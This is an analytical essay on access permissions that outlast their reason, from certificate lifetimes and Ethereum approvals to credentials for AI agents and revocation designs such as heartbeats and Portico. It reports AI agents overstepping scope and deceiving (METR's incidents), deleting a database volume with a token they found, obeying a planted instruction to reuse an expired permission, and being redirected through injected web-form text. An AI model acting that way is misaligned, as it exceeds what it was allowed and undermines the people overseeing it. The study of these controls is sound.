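If a permission lasts L days, its reason ends on day T, and nobody renews it after that, it stays valid for L − T days after the reason ends. If the reason is equally likely to end on any day of the permission's lifetime, the average overrun is L/2 days. Someone who needs the permission all year has to renew it 365/L times. The dates below come from DigiCert, one of the issuers.

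| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Average overrun | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 0.9 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 1.8 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 3.7 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days | 7.8 |

Halving the average overrun doubles the number of renewals. Real overruns can also be longer than those in the table. If a contractor needs a key for two weeks and gets one for 398 days, the key still works for 384 days after the need ends. Renewing early adds to the overrun. If software replaces each 47-day certificate when a third of its life remains, the average overrun rises from 23.5 days to about 31.

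Ma and colleagues used their records of stale certificates to simulate a 90-day limit on certificate lifetimes. The formula predicts that cutting the limit from 398 days to 90 would remove 77 percent of the overrun. The paper's abstract gives a similar figure, 75 percent, but the introduction gives a range of 29 to 67 percent for the reduction in stale days and calls the estimate optimistic. The lower figures would make sense if many certificates already lasted only 90 days, the default at automated issuers such as Let's Encrypt.

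The CA/Browser Forum prefers expiry to revocation partly because browsers almost always enforce a certificate's end date, whereas revocation works only if several parties act in time. However, *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) points out that session resumption may undermine short certificate lifetimes. A browser that has connected to a site before can resume the connection using saved keys, without checking the certificate again.

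The rules for renewal matter as much as a certificate's lifetime, because an issuer may reuse an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain. The ballot eventually cuts the age limit for a reused check from 398 days to 10. Under the old limits, a certificate could still be valid 796 days after anyone last checked who controlled the domain. From 2029 the maximum will be 57 days. A previous owner who tries to renew will soon fail the check, so expiry comes close to testing whether the reason for the certificate still holds.

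An OAuth refresh token has no such test, so a short lifetime for access tokens doesn't end a forgotten connection.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) also reduces the maximum lifetime of certificates for software publishers, from 39 months to 460 days starting in March 2026. By the same formula, the average overrun falls from roughly 590 days to 230.

A 90-day limit would have ended Klue's trial token years before the theft, if nobody had set it to renew automatically. The same limit would not have helped at Opexus, where Muneeb Akhter began deleting databases within minutes of losing his job. A limit short enough to stop him would have logged out every other engineer several times an hour.

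### Renewal while the grantor is still running

Short lifetimes are less of a nuisance if renewal is automatic and stops when the grantor stops. An early version of this idea appears in *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which treats a lease as a set of rights that one party grants to another until a fixed time.

Leases were designed for workstations that kept copies of files from a shared server. For example, a workstation runs a typesetting program and receives a ten-second lease on the program's file. If it needs the file again five seconds later, it can use its own copy without asking the server. After ten seconds, it has to check for a newer version. Anyone who wants to install a new version must wait until each leaseholder has agreed or its lease has run out, so a crashed workstation can delay the update by at most ten seconds.

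Longer leases mean fewer checks but longer waits after a crash. For a file that only one workstation uses, Gray and Cheriton's model gives the number of checks, as a share of what checking at every read would require, as approximately

1/(1 + Rt)

where R is the number of reads per second and t is the length of the lease in seconds. They measured 0.864 reads per second, so a ten-second lease reduces the checks to 1/9.64, or about 10 percent. A longer lease could save only part of that remaining tenth.

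AI agents that start other agents need something similar. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the case in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the agents it launched keep running unseen. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes to make their credentials depend on the supervisor, or parent:

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, and sends it to its sub-agents.
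2. A sub-agent that wants to use a service attaches the latest heartbeat to its request and adds its own signature.
3. The service checks both signatures and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old. For this it needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key.
4. If someone shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop. The sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds, plus any error in the clocks.

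The 40 seconds are the 30-second age limit plus the ten-second interval. Deochake calls this a 90-fold improvement on OAuth, based on a token that lasts an hour. That comparison favors heartbeats, because a site that checks each token with the OAuth server can stop accepting it much sooner than that. The clearer advantage of heartbeats is that access still ends when a network failure keeps the service from reaching any central server.

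Deochake tested the design with five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, and killed their parent while they were working. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the agents made another 175 tool calls in about 45 seconds, and the tokens would have stayed valid for most of an hour. With heartbeats set to end access within 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In another test, Deochake instructed an agent to keep working despite authentication errors. It did, but all ten attempts it made after the heartbeat expired failed.

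Forty-eight calls can still do a lot of damage. The agent at PocketOS needed only one.

Heartbeats can also end access too early. In a simulation where a tenth of the heartbeats went missing, 0.15 percent of legitimate requests failed with a 30-second age limit, and 1.11 percent failed with a ten-second limit. If heartbeats stop arriving for 40 seconds, every sub-agent loses access, even in the middle of a task. A parent can send heartbeats for future periods in advance, but those would also keep working after someone shut the parent down.

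A heartbeat is evidence that the parent is running, but only weak evidence that the work still needs doing. A parent that has finished one job and is waiting for the next still sends heartbeats. The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for status reports, has separate rules for agents that stop reporting and for agents that keep reporting while stuck or under an attacker's control. Someone who steals the parent's signing key could also produce new heartbeats. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) therefore describes Deochake's time limit as holding only under its assumptions about clocks and keys. Zhu and Wang point out that neither expiry nor a missing heartbeat recalls a job that another system has already accepted.

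### Removal after disuse

A system can also check whether anyone still uses a permission, as a stand-in for whether its reason still holds. Android, Google's operating system for phones, introduced such a rule with version 11 in 2020. If a person doesn't use an app for a few months, the phone withdraws the app's access to sensitive things such as the camera, contacts and location, and the app has to ask for it again. Users can exempt an app. Facebook's 90-day limit on apps works on the same principle.

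A disuse rule suits people who use a permission regularly, because it never interrupts them, but it leaves the permission open longer after the reason ends. If the last use comes just as the reason ends, a 90-day disuse limit leaves the permission open for another 90 days, compared with an average of 45 for a fixed 90-day lifetime.

The rule ends some permissions too soon, because some of the most important ones are rarely used. A company may go years without needing the key that restores its backups, then need it urgently when a server fails. Someone who opens an avalanche-warning app only in winter may find in December that it can no longer access their location.

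A rule that ends permissions after a period of disuse misses those that machines keep using after people have lost interest. Under such a rule, each automatic request to emscripten's old storage bucket would have counted as a sign that someone still needed the bucket. A thief's activity would also keep a permission from expiring, unless the system could distinguish it from the owner's.

This remedy best fits Klue's trial token, which Huntress described as "long-disused". The remedy fits Cloudflare's four missed credentials less well, because Cloudflare mistakenly thought they were unused, and an automatic rule based on accurate records might have kept them too.

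### Signals that circumstances have changed

The department or company that records the end of a reason, such as an employee's dismissal or a customer's departure, is often not the one whose system accepts the permission. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, gives organisations a common way to pass on such news. One service subscribes to another's messages about the users they share. If an employer's login system disables an account, for example, it can send a signed message to the subscribers, and each of them can end that person's sessions. Other standard messages report a changed password or a device that no longer meets the company's security rules.

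Software for agents has started to use similar events. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design that keeps an agent's keys in secure hardware, revokes a credential when the user's session with the login provider ends, when an administrator orders it, or when the record of the agent's actions has a gap. The open-source login server Keycloak also supports the framework, according to its 2026 documentation (cited in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, 2026).

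A signal suits a case like Opexus better than any expiry date. An automatic message sent when each dismissal was entered in the personnel record might have closed both brothers' accounts within seconds. This would have worked only if someone had entered both dismissals before the meeting ended.

A permission that depends on signals stays in force when no message arrives, whereas missing heartbeats would end it. It therefore continues if a message is lost or nobody reports the event. Klue's abandoned trial would probably have produced no message, because the standard messages are about accounts, sessions and devices, and nothing had happened to any of those. No standard message exists for a finished task, although organisations can define their own. Surapani and colleagues include task completion among the events that should trigger revocation, but a person or program still has to report it.

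A signal can also arrive while the reason still holds. A laptop that misses a security update may fail its company's check while its owner is halfway through legitimate work. Suspending access would be less drastic than revoking it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a model for chains of agents, separates the limits of an agent's authority from the part it may use at the moment. Under this model, designers should specify whether a security change restricts agents further down the chain before anyone revokes their credentials. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit needed that kind of temporary control.

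### Ending access with a subtask

Santos-Grueiro comes closest to checking directly whether the reason still holds, by attaching each temporary permission to one part of a task. A program called Portico sits between a coding agent and its tools. Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end each extra permission, and what it may never use.

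In Santos-Grueiro's timeout example, the agent starts with one source file, `src/api.py`, and briefly needs a second, `src/serialization.py`. The whole sequence runs as follows:

1. At the start, the agent can use `src/api.py`, the test file for it and the command that runs the tests.
2. The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. Portico refuses, because the contract never allows that file.
3. The agent requests access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract allows this on request, so Portico issues *handles*, temporary references that each work for one file and one kind of action.
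4. The agent uses one handle to read the file and another to edit it.
5. The tests pass. Portico cancels the handles, and the agent is back to what it had at the start.
6. The agent tries an old handle again. Portico refuses, because the handle is out of date.
7. The agent tries the packaging notes again, and Portico refuses for the same reason as before.

The agent gets the same answer for the packaging notes throughout, but the answer for the serialization file changes from no to yes and back to no. A fixed list of allowed files can't represent that change. The agent also can't end or extend a permission by writing that it has finished, because Portico runs the tests itself and ignores such claims. After step 5 the agent may still remember the file's name, but knowing the name doesn't give it access.

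Santos-Grueiro measured the effect of revocation by comparing Portico with a version that never cancels a handle. Both versions started with the same access and granted the same extra permissions at the same turns.

| Result | With revocation | Without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that completed the task | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Runs that stayed within the contract | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later attempts to reread the file that succeeded | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

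The scope, the timing of the grants and every decision before the tests passed were the same. Only the cancellation differed, so it must account for the difference in the last row. If Portico had instead given the agent less access from the start, it might also have refused the later attempts, but nobody could have separated the effect of a narrower scope from that of an earlier end.

The result is also close to inevitable, since a program that cancels handles should refuse cancelled ones. It is better read as showing that Portico works as designed than as estimating how much harm it would prevent. Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs as checks on reproducibility, not as independent samples, so ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds.

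Further tests extended the comparison to more serious actions: changing files, changing a project's version history and sending messages to dummy internet addresses. In six cases, the language model Qwen3-Coder 30B used a temporary permission properly, then received a planted instruction to use it again after it had ended. All six late actions went through without revocation, and none did with it. Because the instruction was planted, these tests can't measure how often an agent would reuse an old permission on its own.

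Portico also hides expired permissions from the agent, but its checks at the moment of use prevented forbidden actions even without this. Santos-Grueiro tested a version that let the agent propose actions on a wider range of files but applied the same checks before carrying them out, and it also allowed no forbidden actions. Hiding the options had no consistent effect on how many proposals the checks blocked. In one set of 20 runs, they blocked 84 proposals in this version and 67 under Portico, but in a smaller set they blocked 39 in this version and 48 under Portico.

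Most of the experiments used small projects built for the purpose. Santos-Grueiro also ran 14 tasks on real open-source projects, including Flask and Requests. Every setup in the main comparison completed all 14 without a forbidden action, including one that had no revocation. These results show that Portico can operate on real code, but not whether it prevents forbidden actions there.

Portico's protection depends on a correct contract and on complete control of the agent's tools. If the contract allows the wrong file, so does Portico. If the agent can reach a file through a shell that bypasses Portico, cancelling the handle does not block access to that file. If the tests pass after Portico has approved an action, that action needs a second check immediately before it takes effect.

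Even here, the system checks a proxy for whether the agent still needs the permission. Passing tests are good evidence that the agent has finished with the second file, but the permission ends too early if a reviewer finds a mistake in that file an hour later, and it lasts too long if the tests keep failing for an unrelated reason after the edit is done.

### Interrupted work and repeated prompts

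Ending permissions promptly leaves some work undone. In a supplementary set of 42 combinations of contract and model, agents completed 31 with revocation and all 42 without it. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed a permission too early or gave no way to reopen it, and to models that didn't ask for a new one. With revocation, agents stayed within their contracts in all 42 combinations, so the failures were visible as unfinished tasks.

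A larger comparison had similar results. Across 37 coding tasks with five runs each, agents finished 161 of 185 runs under Portico and 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools and files. About 8 percent of the runs with the fixed list went outside the contract, and none did under Portico. The 19 extra finished runs may be worth more than the stricter limits to a developer fixing a web page, but probably not when an agent has access to a payroll.

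Someone also has to write the contracts. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates could reproduce 35 of 36 contract structures in a test on new cases, but did not measure how long people take to write or review a contract. The contractor's company never set an expiry date on its key, so it seems unlikely to write down the closing event for every file.

If the system asks a person instead, each renewal of an agent's permission may interrupt them, whereas a server can renew a certificate eight times a year without anyone noticing. With task-bound approvals like those Zhang and colleagues tested, users must answer the same questions again for each new task, and Anthropic's testers became less careful as the prompts accumulated.

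Users can also avoid repeated prompts by approving more than they need to. A developer whose agent asks for the same file five times in an afternoon may give it permanent access to the whole project. In that case, the short-lived permission leads to a worse result than a single approval for the day would have. None of the experiments with Portico measured this, because requests were decided by a written contract rather than a user who could tire of them.

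Saving the strictest checks for actions that nobody can undo is one way to reduce the burden of checking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a general framework along these lines for handing tasks to AI agents. Before delegating, a person or agent would consider how long the task will last, how much harm a failure would do and whether the task's effects can be reversed. Deleting a database or sending an email would call for tighter control than drafting the email. Oversight would change with circumstances, and monitoring could be continuous, periodic or triggered by events. Agents would also question requests that broke no rule but were unclear in context.

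For lapsed permissions, this could mean letting an agent keep its permission to read a project for weeks but requiring new approval before each deletion. That would need far fewer prompts than renewing every permission. But Tomašev and colleagues propose this without testing it, whereas Santos-Grueiro compared the same agent with and without revocation. It may also be hard to tell which actions are reversible. At Railway, customers could undo a volume deletion made on the website, but not one made through the API.

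## How common the failure is and how far the cases generalise

Nobody seems to have measured how often people, programs or AI agents use permissions whose reasons have ended. To calculate such a rate, someone would have to multiply three shares:

share of grants used after they lapse = (share whose reason ends) × (share of those that still work) × (share of those that someone then uses)

Suppose a company has issued 1,000 keys. The reason for 400 of them ends, 300 of those 400 still work, and someone later uses 3 of the 300. The rate of lapsed use, meaning the share of all issued keys used after their reason ended, is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3 percent. An auditor who tested only whether each key works would count those 300 and the 600 that people still need, and would correctly report that 90 percent of the keys are active. That figure is 300 times the rate of lapsed use.

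Most published figures are like the auditor's, because a computer can test whether a key works or how old it is. The most reliable figures come from complete records, followed by technical scans and then surveys.

### Spending approvals on Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that anyone can read in full. People trade digital tokens on it through applications. Before a trade, the user approves the application to move up to a set amount of one token out of the user's account. The approval stays valid after the trade. Each approval costs a fee, so applications often ask for an unlimited one that also covers later trades.

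Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, searched every Ethereum transaction up to 31 July 2021 and found 25.4 million that set an approval. About 60 percent of these were unlimited, and only 1.8 percent set the amount to zero, which is how a user revokes an approval. All 22 applications they examined asked for unlimited approval by default. They also checked who still had a working approval for three of the most widely used tokens:

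| | USDC | USDT | DAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 734,307 | 1,058,617 | 319,913 |
| No working approval | 2.3% | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Working approval, empty account | 79.2% | 74.6% | 66.0% |
| Working approval and tokens to take | 18.5% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

About 97 percent of these users had a working approval, and 22 percent also had tokens that an application could move immediately. An empty account is safe only until new tokens arrive, because the approval covers those too.

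These records show who approved which application, whether the approval still works and whether anyone used it, but not whether the user meant to trade again. Wang and colleagues sorted about 1.5 million histories, each covering one user's dealings with one application in one token. In 46 percent, the user approved once and the application moved tokens once. In another 20 percent, the user approved and the application never moved any tokens. Many of these users had probably finished with the application, but someone who trades once a year may have chosen an unlimited approval to cover next year's trade. The 97 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of users with a lapsed approval for these tokens.

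The study is better evidence of how rarely people limit or revoke their approvals. Wang and colleagues defined good practice as approving only the amount to be spent, or revoking the approval after the last trade. Only 0.2 percent of the histories met that standard.

The listed thefts total about $180 million, but most of that loss did not come from old approvals that had outlived their reason. An attack on an application called Badger in December 2021 accounted for $120 million. Someone had tampered with Badger's website so that visitors approved the thief's own addresses, and those approvals never had a valid reason. Old approvals could have mattered more in the attacks on Furucombo and Multichain, which together cost about $60 million, because thieves exploited flaws in legitimate applications to take tokens that users had approved earlier.

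A more recent loss has the same problem. On 25 January 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in SwapNet, a service that some people used through the trading application Matcha Meta. Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem* puts the loss at $13.43 million from 18 users. One user lost about $13.34 million of that, from tokens that had become exposed only 12 blocks (batches of transactions) before the attack. That user was presumably still using the service, so the reason for the approval had probably not ended. The other 17 users lost about $90,000 together. Some of their approvals may have been left over from old trades, but Matcha Meta does not say how old the approvals were.

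By then Matcha Meta's default was an approval that worked for only one trade. This default covered 90 percent of transactions, and nobody who kept to it lost anything. The habits that Wang and colleagues recorded in 2021 may therefore be out of date for at least some applications. Direct approvals are still a risk. Revoke.cash's *SwapNet Hack* points out that SwapNet paused its programs without fixing them and could switch them on again, so anyone who approved them directly should still revoke those approvals.

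Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction*, studied 403 approvals after attacks became public, following them for 30 days across six incidents. At Unibot, a trading service, 44 accounts in the study had a working approval when the attack became public, and half had revoked it within about five hours and 35 minutes. People evidently can revoke quickly when given a reason, though the holders of 44 accounts in a well-publicised theft are not typical users.

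One Unibot user who hadn't revoked the approval bought the stolen tokens back and lost them again 60 seconds later. The user bought more, which were stolen after 84 seconds. There was no new approval in between, so both thefts used the old one. This is a partial case because the end of the reason for the approval is an inference. Someone who has just lost tokens through an application would probably not want it to have access to more, but this user may not have known how the first tokens disappeared, and may still have wanted to trade through Unibot.

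After 30 days, 97 of the 403 approvals still worked on accounts that held tokens. In all 97 cases, the developers had closed the route the thieves had used. A count of working approvals would include all 97, although none was still open to the original attack.

### Scans for old and leaked credentials

There is no complete record of ordinary passwords and keys, so security companies scan what they can reach. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, searches the public code on GitHub. Its report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), describes a retest of leaked credentials that the company had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025 and over 64 percent a year later, so only about one in twelve of those that worked in 2025 had stopped working by 2026.

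One of the report's headings shortens this to "64% of secrets leaked in 2022", which leaves out the condition that the credentials had worked in 2022. That condition can make a large difference to the percentage. GitGuardian also examined 33,185 different credentials that malware had collected from developers' machines and found that at least 3,760, or about 11 percent, still worked.

The 64 percent is also a poor count of lapsed permissions. GitGuardian says many organisations leave a leaked key alone because replacing it could break the systems that depend on it. The reason for such a key still holds, and the organisation should have replaced it because it leaked, as Cloudflare should have replaced its credentials after the theft at Okta. Some of the 64 percent must be forgotten credentials like Klue's trial token, but nobody knows how many.

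GitGuardian and Google matched 4.5 percent of a million leaked private keys to trusted website certificates. Half of the matched keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, but by September 2025 only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid. Much of the contrast with leaked API keys is probably because certificates always have an end date, while many API keys don't. The comparison is rough because the private keys leaked in different years.

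Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports the age of access keys that still worked in September 2026. Among accounts with such a key, the key was more than three years old for 30 percent of users on Amazon's cloud service, 29 percent of program accounts on Google's and about 13 percent of registered applications on Microsoft's. The sample is thousands of organisations, all customers of Datadog, which sells monitoring software.

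A key's age is weak evidence on its own that the key is no longer needed. A three-year-old key used for a nightly backup is needed as much as it was on the first day. The trend looks more worrying, because the figures have risen since 2023, when they were 20 percent for Amazon and about 17 percent for Google. But part of the rise may come from a change in who still uses keys. Datadog also found that the share of organisations relying entirely on central logins rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 63 percent in 2026. If careful organisations stop using long-lived keys, the remaining keys will be older on average, even if there are fewer of them.

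A figure from Entro Security comes closer to measuring lapsed permissions because it covers people who are known to have left their jobs. NHIMG, which publishes research on credentials for machines, cites Entro as finding that 91 percent of former employees' tokens remain active. That share is very high, but Entro has a commercial interest in it because it sells products for managing such tokens. The figure may also include tokens that run programs the company still needs, and the reason for those tokens did not end when the employee left.

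### Surveys, and the figure of 47 days

Surveys are less direct evidence because they rely on people's accounts of their organisation's practice. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 professionals and found that 21 percent had a formal process for retiring AI agents. In the same month, CyberArk, which sells software for controlling privileged access, surveyed 500 security practitioners in the United States. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, 1 percent had fully adopted "just-in-time" access, which exists only while someone needs it, and 91 percent said at least half of their privileged access was always on.

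An organisation may retire its agents without a formal process, or have a process and fail to follow it, as Opexus apparently did. Always-on access can outlast its reason, but it hasn't done so while people still need it. The 1 percent figure counts only companies that have "fully" moved to the new method, so it would exclude one that had moved nine tenths of its access. These surveys are reasonable evidence that lasting access is normal where agents work, but that is only the first condition for the failure.

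O'Reilly also cites a report by Delinea, a competitor of CyberArk, that helps explain why. In it, 74 percent of organisations said that programs and AI agents need standing access to meet uptime expectations, and 59 percent said they had no workable alternative.

Several articles say that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed, and attribute the figure to OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. The earliest identifiable version is a blog post by Okta, the login company, which credits "OWASP's NHI7 report" without a link. The post appeared again on the Cloud Security Alliance's website in February 2026 as Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, by the head of product strategy for Okta's AI agent business. Later writers could then find the figure under the Alliance's name, and *The Expiry*, on thesythesis.ai, states it as fact with no source in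 the sentence.

The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) describes NHI7 as the "Long-Lived Secrets" entry in a list of ten risks from non-human identities, meaning accounts and credentials that belong to programs. The entry is not a study of how long credentials last. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the list ranks risks by OWASP's usual criteria. The security company Astrix summarises the same entry in its own *OWASP NHI Top 10*, which gives several percentages from other reports but no average of 47 days.

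The 47-day figure would also be very hard to produce, because averaging the days since each credential was last needed requires knowing when each need ended, and organisations rarely record that. By coincidence or confusion, 47 days is also the maximum lifetime of new website certificates from March 2029, an unrelated limit. Okta's post is also careless about the Drift campaign, which it presents as a case of tokens whose business need had ended, although most of the affected companies were apparently still using the product. The 47-day figure should not be cited unless someone produces the measurement behind it.

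### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

There is no equivalent of the Ethereum record for AI agents. The largest careful collection is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they might cause harm. As of June 2026 it listed 44 incidents, and in each one an agent acted clearly against its user's intention.

Eighteen of the 44 cases come from METR's own tests of models' abilities. METR chose the ones it found most interesting in a quick review of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on three of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

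The catalogue gives no failure rate because METR did not count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The sources also distort comparisons between companies. Anthropic's models account for 21 of the 24 public incidents, which could mean that they misbehave more often or that Anthropic describes misbehaviour in more detail. METR cannot rule out that companies missed or did not disclose much worse incidents.

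METR scores each incident for *overreach*, how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for *deception*, what it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both. Neither score depends on when the agent received its access or whether the reason for it had ended. An agent that knowingly exceeded its scope would be scored for overreach whether it used a key left over from last month's task or one it was never meant to have.

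METR's catalogue is also too narrow for this purpose, because it only includes cases where an agent deliberately acts against someone's intention. An agent that doesn't know its task is over would not qualify, so few of the 44 entries could involve lapsed permissions even if the failure were common. Facebook's 90-day limit produced thousands of probable cases of such unknowing use.

### From ordinary software to AI agents

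With no rate for agents, the case for expecting lapsed permissions there rests largely on an argument from ordinary software:

1. Systems check whether a permission is valid, not whether its reason still holds.
2. Reasons end without any event that the system can detect.
3. Holders use whatever access works.
4. AI agents with lasting access will therefore use permissions whose reasons have ended.

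The premise about validity describes databases and websites well, but one could object that it reflects a limitation of old software. A language model can interpret a sentence such as "the migration is finished", which a database can't. Okta proposes that systems check whether each token should still be used, and a model placed between the agent and its tools could try to make that judgment. Progent, the automatic policy that Zhang and colleagues tested, works in much this way and let very few attacks through.

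Such a check can fail through poor judgement or missing information. Anthropic's classifier sometimes mistook an old approval for consent to a new action. Even with such a check in place, the service that receives the request usually checks only the token. Railway's API, for example, had no access to the conversation in which PocketOS's agent decided to delete a volume. The premise is true of most systems in use now, but could be true of fewer as such checks spread.

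The end of a permission's reason is sometimes visible, as when Opexus fired two people in a meeting or Facebook deliberately closed instant personalization. Agents may even be easier to track than people, because the framework can log every tool call, every passing test and the end of every session, while a contractor who has finished a migration leaves far fewer records.

But the software has to connect the event to the permission, and it often doesn't. In Khan's tests, the tool acted after the user had seen that the run was cancelled. Some requests to agents, such as the one that led Ash to watch a file indefinitely, also have no end to detect. A more accurate premise would be that reasons often end without any event that the system ties to the permission. This weaker premise is enough for the argument. It also explains why Portico works, since its contracts tie the event to the permission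 in advance.

The premise that holders use whatever access works is the most doubtful of the three. Most leftover access probably goes unused. Microsoft kept its access to Facebook data for about three years with no documented use, and a fifth of the Ethereum histories contain an approval that the application never used. Agents can also read their context and may notice that a task is over. Ash stopped checking its files once they were stable, and GPT-5.6 could usually determine from a full history whether a grant still applied.

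The same model could not do this, however, with only a short extract of the history. Agents on long jobs often work from shortened histories, and an agent that starts a new job may have no history of the old one. Without an attacker, an agent is probably most likely to use a lapsed permission in this second situation. One agent finishes its task and stops, as it should. A week later, another agent on a different task meets an error, searches the project's files for a workaround and finds the first agent's key. Nothing in the new conversation explains what the key was for. PocketOS's agent found and used a token in much this way, although the reason for that token had probably not ended. Jha and colleagues found that agents often go beyond their task after an ordinary error, but all the tasks they tested were still open, so their rate can't be applied to this situation.

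With saved approvals, the failure requires even less action by the agent, because the framework applies them without showing the model. An agent that proposes a reasonable command cannot tell that the command runs without a prompt only because of an approval left over from a finished task.

A further objection is that many of the cases needed an attacker. Thieves used the old credentials at Klue and SpyCloud, a stranger took over AgreeTo's address, and in Santos-Grueiro's most serious tests someone had planted the instruction to reuse an expired permission. On this view, old permissions would mostly do no harm without an attacker, and defences against theft would be more worthwhile than expiry dates.

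The objection is right about those cases, so any rate will depend on how many attackers are trying. It doesn't cover the 90-day limit, Replit's code freeze or Khan's cancelled runs, where the original holder acted without help from an intruder. It is also less reassuring for agents than for people, because a thief has to steal an employee's old key to use it, but may be able to use an agent's just by putting text where the agent will read it, as Noma did with a web form at Salesforce. Removing the old permission would then help even if the agent still followed instructions in the text.

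The evidence is skewed towards cases that caused harm. A company that loses its database may publish a long account of it, but it probably won't report that an agent found an old key and left it alone. METR picked its most interesting cases. A collection like this can't show that agents often misuse lapsed permissions.

If a contractor reruns an old query out of curiosity, or an agent reads a file it no longer needs, probably nobody will notice. Reported cases may therefore make lapsed use look more harmful than it typically is, and also rarer. Khan's tests are less prone to this bias because Khan fixed the criteria for failure in advance and reported the frameworks that passed. They show that some agent software acts after the user has withdrawn permission, but not how often users cancel at a moment when it matters.

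So the conclusion holds if "will" means that some agents will sometimes do this. A stronger claim requires the last of the three shares, the proportion of lapsed permissions that still work and that someone goes on to use. An experiment could estimate this share for agents. Researchers would record the reason for each permission and the event that ends it, as Santos-Grueiro's contracts do. They would then leave the lapsed permissions available while agents did new, ordinary tasks, without planting any instruction to use them, and count how often the agents had the chance to use one and how often they did.
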